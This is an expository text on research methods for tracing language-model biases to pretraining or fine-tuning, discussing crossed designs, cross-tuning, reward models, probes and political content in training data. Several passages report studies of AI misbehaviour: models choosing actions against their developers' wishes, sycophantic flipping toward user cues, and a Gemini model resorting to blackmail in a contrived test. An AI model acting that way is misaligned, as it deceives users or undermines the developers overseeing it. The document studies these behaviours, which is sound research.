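The missing base model matters less if the analyst has fine-tuned the assistant further, because the assistant is then the right baseline, though calling it a "base model" is misleading. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* uses that term for its starting model, which tended to justify its answers with remarks like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions or feelings". The developer had already trained the model to talk about itself in this way, but a reader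 who took the term literally would think the comparison started from a model without post-training.

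## Finding out whether a bias came from pretraining or fine-tuning

Subtracting a base model's scores from those of its fine-tuned version gives the effect of one body of text on one base model. That effect can depend on the base model as well as the text, so a gap between groups that grows during fine-tuning can't automatically be attributed to the text alone. Suppose two base models each have a gap of 0.02, and fine-tuning them on the same text raises it to 0.30 in the first and 0.10 in the second. Something about the first base model made it respond more strongly to the text, even though both models started with the same gap.

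### Crossing two base models with two texts

To compare the influence of the base model with that of the text, researchers have to vary both. In a crossed design, they fine-tune every base model on every text. Here are invented group gaps for the four models that result from two of each:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Base model B | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The pretraining effect is the average difference between the rows, and the data effect is the average difference between the columns:

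$$P = \frac{(0.30-0.10)+(0.26-0.05)}{2} = 0.205$$

$$D = \frac{(0.30-0.26)+(0.10-0.05)}{2} = 0.045$$

The interaction measures whether the effect of the text depends on the base model:

$$I = (0.30-0.26)-(0.10-0.05) = -0.01$$

The interaction is almost zero, so the choice of text matters about equally for both base models. If the top row were 0.30 and 0.05 and the bottom row 0.05 and 0.30, both average effects would be zero and the interaction would be 0.50. The bias would then come from particular combinations of base model and text, and could not be attributed to either one alone.

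Chance differences between training runs add noise to all three numbers. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each combination has *R* runs, the standard error is σ/√*R* for *P* and *D* and twice that for *I*. With σ = 0.04 and one run per combination, the pretraining effect is five standard errors from zero and the data effect only about one. With three runs per combination, or twelve in all, the data effect is still just under two standard errors from zero.

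The name "pretraining effect" is also slightly misleading, because *P* includes every difference between the two base models, and they usually differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text. *D* depends on which fine-tuning texts the researchers chose. Two general collections of instructions will probably produce a smaller *D* than a Christian forum and a stock-trading forum would, so a small *D* doesn't show that fine-tuning can't change a bias.

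### The bias transfer hypothesis

Researchers asked a similar question about classifiers before chatbots became common. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis" that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into a model's behavior after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, to guess people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments.

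Before fine-tuning, they altered the pretrained model by adding random noise or by removing gender associations from its word representations. They also fine-tuned a model with random weights instead of pretrained ones. None of these changes had much effect on the occupation classifier's bias. However strongly they removed the gender associations, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Across occupations, the biases of classifiers with and without pretraining were correlated at 0.93.

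The fine-tuning data predicted the bias better. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the classifier's relative success on them. But balancing the pronouns in the data hardly changed the bias of the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues point out that the share of pronouns is only a rough measure of the bias in the data, because balancing it doesn't change the wording of the biographies.

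An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), had more success changing a model before fine-tuning it for a task. It first fine-tuned the model to reduce bias, and the reduction could persist after later fine-tuning on another task. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned in pretraining.

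These results may not carry over to models that write text. The occupation classifier learned from over 400,000 biographies, each labelled with the occupation it had to predict. An assistant gets questions on subjects that its fine-tuning text never covered, so pretraining could have more influence on its answers.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used a crossed design they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, on each of two datasets. One was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, which OLMo's developers had used to fine-tune OLMo. The other was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and which Google had used to fine-tune T5. Three random seeds per combination gave twelve models.

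They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment known from psychology. In the test for anchoring, for example, the model chooses how much of a resource to allocate to a project. In one version, the prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If this question raises the model's answer, the model shows anchoring. Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people. Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping and favoring one's own group, resemble opinions about groups.

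#### Variation between training runs

Changing only the random seed for fine-tuning sometimes changed the bias scores a lot. Three runs of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Three runs of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, favoritism towards one's own group. An analyst with only the third T5 model would have reported that training on Flan produces strong in-group bias.

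Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 45% and 46% across the three OLMo runs and at 51% across the three T5 runs. A model's biases can therefore vary between runs even when its accuracy on an ordinary benchmark is stable.

Averaging over seeds helps, but three seeds may not be enough. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues take this as evidence that the original patterns largely survive, but well over half of the variation between biases remains unexplained, though some of that may come from differences in training method.

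#### Do models group by base model or by data?

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and measured the distances between vectors. They then grouped the models in two ways, by base model and by fine-tuning data, and checked which grouping put similar models together. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If *a* is a model's average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the models in the other group, its score is

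$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other. A repeat of the comparison used longer vectors, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias.

| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
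| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data, and an algorithm that grouped the models without any labels also mostly separated them by base model. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The evidence supports a more limited claim, that the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. All of the silhouette scores are close to zero, and two models with the same base still differed a great deal. On average, they were only 11% closer together than two models with different bases. The corresponding figure for fine-tuning data was 4%.

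The biases also differ in ways the overall pattern doesn't show. The table below applies the calculation from the invented example to three of the biases, using the average scores that Itzhak and colleagues report. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. The standard errors are rough estimates from the spread between seeds.

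| | Belief bias | Loss aversion | In-group bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| OLMo on Flan | −0.23 | −0.09 | 0.31 |
| T5 on Tulu-2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| T5 on Flan | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Pretraining effect (T5 minus OLMo) | 0.305 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
| Data effect (Tulu-2 minus Flan) | 0.005 | 0.235 | 0.065 |
| Standard error of each effect | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

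Belief bias depended on the base model, and loss aversion depended on the fine-tuning data. For in-group bias, the most relevant to opinions about groups, results varied too much between runs to show either effect. Some of the 32 biases will show a clear pattern by chance, so the loss aversion result needs repeating. Still, the claim that "bias comes from pretraining" may hold on average but not for the particular bias an analyst cares about.

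#### The limits of low-rank fine-tuning

To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, the change has a rank of at most *r*, which restricts how training can alter the model. Itzhak and colleagues used fairly high ranks and checked that their models improved on MMLU by at least 85% as much as the original models did. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

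The T5 models fine-tuned on the reduced Flan dataset did not reproduce the strongest biases of Google's Flan-T5. Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias, 0.90 for in-group bias and 0.86 for status quo bias, while these T5 models averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. Fuller training on more examples might have increased the effect of the data, so the experiment may underestimate how much fine-tuning can affect bias.

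Itzhak and colleagues addressed this concern with six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned. Three used Llama 2 7B and three used Mistral 7B, and the fine-tuning data varied within each set. These models also grouped better by base model than by fine-tuning data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. The result is encouraging, but six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the division by base model would score highest one time in ten by chance.

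### The same preferences on two base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, offer evidence closer to expressed opinions. They studied reward models, which are language models retrained to score answers by how much people would like them. Developers use those scores in post-training. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

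Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models on 27 positive prompts, such as one about the greatest thing ever, and 27 negative ones, such as one about the worst. On the positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while reward models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves gave to these words differed in the same way, even in versions without post-training.

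Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical settings on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the data grew, and was mostly gone by roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from the other two at that point. The relative importance of pretraining therefore depends partly on the amount of fine-tuning data, which an experiment can't show if all its datasets are the same size.

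This experiment also used LoRA, and scores for single words may not predict what an assistant writes at length. The reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been post-trained, so some of the difference between them could have come from Meta's and Google's post-training. The pretrained versions showed a similar pattern, which makes that less likely to be the main cause.

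### Changing only the pretraining text

Comparing Llama with Gemma can't show which part of pretraining matters. A better test is to pretrain copies of one model design on different text, then give each copy the same post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did it in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each run used about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

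One study examined how models portray AI systems. Its test describes a situation that an AI assistant might face, such as designing its own successor, and offers one action that respects the developers' wishes and one that doesn't. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering most discussion of AI out of the pretraining text lowered the rate to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

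Many of these documents described situations from the test, but the good documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. The bad documents did not change the rate on those questions.

Both models received identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Differences caused by pretraining text can therefore last through post-training.

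The model trained on the bad documents was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behavior early on may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. The effect of post-training depended on the pretraining data enough to reverse the order of the two models, so someone who measured only the base models would have predicted the wrong one to be worse after post-training.

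### Tendencies that show only after fine-tuning

An inherited bias, as defined earlier, is one the base model already showed, but pretraining can also matter when the base model shows almost no bias. On the test of belief bias, the base OLMo scored 0.04 and the base T5 scored −0.03. After training on Tulu-2, their averages were −0.20 and 0.08. The same training data was followed by shifts of −0.24 in OLMo and +0.11 in T5, so the data alone can't explain either shift.

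Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a latent bias, which pretraining leaves inside the model, from an observed bias, which appears in its answers. They assume that fine-tuning brings out the latent bias and that random seeds affect only how strongly it appears. The scores fit this assumption, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the two base models learn differently from the same examples, so evidence for a latent bias has to come from inside the base model.

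#### Looking for the tendency with a probe

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for such evidence in five families of models. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact or a made-up earlier answer from the model. A model "flips" if it gets the question right without the cue but chooses the wrong answer suggested by the cue when it is there. These are the numbers of flips:

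| Family | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

The counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a model can flip only on questions it otherwise gets right, and base models may get fewer right. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also give flips as a percentage of those questions, which was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

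To see whether the base models had a hidden tendency to follow the cues, they used a probe, a simple test of whether a model's hidden states contain some piece of information. They averaged the hidden states for prompts on which a model flipped, did the same for prompts on which it resisted, and took the direction from one average to the other:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flip}} - \mu_{\text{resist}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flip}} - \mu_{\text{resist}} \rVert}$$

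The probe predicts a higher probability of a flip the further a new prompt's hidden state lies along *d*. Its accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the assistants, accuracy averaged between 0.69 and 0.82 on datasets not used to find the direction. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states restored the right answer in 7 to 20% of flips, while subtracting a random direction restored it in under 5%. The direction therefore influences the answers, though it accounts for only some of the flips.

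Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so Gupta and colleagues used the assistants' labels instead. They gave each base model the same prompts and tested whether a probe could predict from its hidden states whether its assistant would later flip or resist. Because a probe could succeed just by recognizing hard questions, they ran it again on the prompts without the cues and subtracted that accuracy from the original accuracy.

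The difference was between 0.01 and 0.09 in the four families other than Qwen. Most of it came from cues in which a user suggested an answer, where it averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for five other kinds of cue. Plausibly, these base models already represented the user's suggestion and post-training made them act on it. There is little sign of a latent tendency to follow the other cues, but the probe could have missed one because it checks only for a linear direction in the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

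Qwen is the exception, since its base model followed the cues more often than its assistant did. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether this explains the result. If it does, Qwen picked up the tendency during pretraining, but the tendency originated in another model's post-training.

#### Comparing hidden states before and after

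Another approach compares the hidden states of the two models directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took 10,000 ordinary web texts, ran each one through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{F}_{ij} - h^{0}_{ij}\right)$$

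Here *h* is the hidden state at token *j* of text *i*, in the fine-tuned model *F* or the starting model 0. Translating the averages into tokens often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". An AI agent that received this information identified specific details of the fine-tuning over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models.

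The result shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a constant trace in a model, but not whether fine-tuning created a tendency or strengthened an existing one. To find out, an analyst would have to test whether the same direction already carries information in the starting model, much as Gupta and colleagues did.

The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not realistically represent assistants, whose post-training covers many subjects. Many of their starting models were already assistants, so a tendency from the developer's post-training would count as present from the start.

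### When stances change during post-training

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues calculated each topic's average probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition, as described earlier, at many points during post-training. They summarized the changes with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of stance *s* on topic *T* from the start of a training stage to its end:

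$$M_s(T) = v_s^{\text{end}}(T) - v_s^{\text{start}}(T)$$

Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training (a drift time of 0.09). Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

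The examples differed in a similar way. Of those related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so developers could change an assistant's stances without intending to.

Next came preference training on standard datasets, in which people or models have marked the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared DPO with two other methods. PPO trains a reward model and then rewards the language model for high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting version. This table shows the drift magnitude for neutral answers after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback:

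| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is fair for only some of them. SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. A safer claim is that preference training usually changed stances less than supervised fine-tuning on WildChat did.

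One reason is that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. The choice of method mattered much more when Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answers were marked as better, the drift towards support on immigration was 0.53 for DPO, 0.15 for SimPO and zero for PPO. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances if the preferences are about stances, which fits Liu and colleagues' experiments with planted survey answers.

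Two other results suggest that much of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning. In Gupta and colleagues' analysis of OLMo 2, the tendency to follow cues rose most at that stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that two Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished versions on tests of refusals, cheating and other safety-related behavior. The researchers don't extend this claim to other companies' models. Their comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised fine-tuning, because every model in it had both.

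### Political content in the training data

If a model's opinions come from its training text, similar opinions should appear in that text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues checked this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

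| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Preference training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

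Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the widest margin in the fine-tuning data. The left-to-right ratios depend on the labels, which are hard to get right when over 90% of documents are neutral. If the labelling models mislabelled 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as political, those errors would make up about a third of the documents labelled political. On news articles, the models also missed more left-leaning than right-leaning texts, which would make the true ratios higher. A separate check based on the political leaning of news outlets in three of the pretraining datasets also found a left-leaning imbalance.

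Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They counted the documents that supported a policy, *S*, and those that opposed it, *O*, and calculated (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*). With 70 documents in favor and 30 against, this gives 0.4. They tested the models on 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They combined six wordings of each statement with twelve instructions and sampled 30 answers per combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

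The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 between the OLMo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 between the supervised fine-tuned version and its fine-tuning data, and 0.66 between Pythia and The Pile.

#### What eight issues can show

A correlation over eight points is imprecise. The usual way to calculate an interval is to transform the correlation *r* to

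$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With eight issues, the standard error of *z* is 0.45. A correlation of 0.88 has a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's interval includes zero. The intervals also treat the eight issues as independent, but people and texts on the left tend to favor many of the same policies together.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. Suppose a corpus scores +0.6 on four policies and −0.6 on four others, and a model scores +0.1 on the first four and −0.1 on the others. The correlation is 1, but the model's stances are a sixth as strong. Almost any model with mildly progressive answers would correlate well with almost any corpus that leans left.

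The bigger obstacle to tracing a model's opinions to their source is that the datasets resemble each other. The stances in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably correlate well with Dolma 3, a dataset its developers didn't use. The fine-tuning data also lean in the same directions. So a high correlation between a model and its own data can't show which dataset or stage of training gave the model its opinions.

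OLMo 3 leaned in the same directions before post-training as it did afterwards, so those leanings can't have originated in post-training. The base model's stances were weaker, and two of the eight were too weak to be statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause. Establishing one would take an experiment like that of Tice and colleagues, but one that varied the political content of the pretraining text.

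### Where the findings conflict

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values. These conclusions could both be true of the four models in the invented example, because Bhatia and colleagues studied changes within a model and Itzhak and colleagues studied differences between finished models. Suppose both base models start with a gap of 0.02. Fine-tuning then raises the gap in every model, by 0.16 on average, so an analyst who follows the models through training will see the bias appear during fine-tuning. The finished models still differ mainly by base model, with a pretraining effect of 0.205 and a data effect of 0.045.

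The choice of fine-tuning data mattered a lot for stances on immigration in one paper and fairly little for the average cognitive bias in the other. One likely reason is that WildChat and Alpaca contain many examples of how to answer questions on the tested topics, whereas Tulu-2 and Flan may contain few that teach anything about the status quo, for example. When the fine-tuning data doesn't cover a topic, a model's answers depend on its pretraining. *Value Drifts* already has the four base models and two datasets needed to test this explanation for stances. Calculating pretraining and data effects for each topic, with several seeds per combination of model and dataset, would allow a direct comparison with cross-tuning.

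Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* shows that the origin can differ even between traits of one model. The researchers studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. They fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied the source of the answers. The doubts about the date and the blackmail persisted when the answers came from another Gemini model, but largely went away when they came from OLMo's own data. The negative emotion depended more on which prompts were in the data, and partly on the base model.

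The same experiment shows that training examples can influence a model even when deleting them changes little. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the ones from OLMo's data removed the doubts about the date, but deleting the prompts and answers had almost no effect. To test whether a forum's replies about a religious group gave a model its attitude toward that group, it is therefore worth training one version without those exchanges and another with the same posts but neutral replies.
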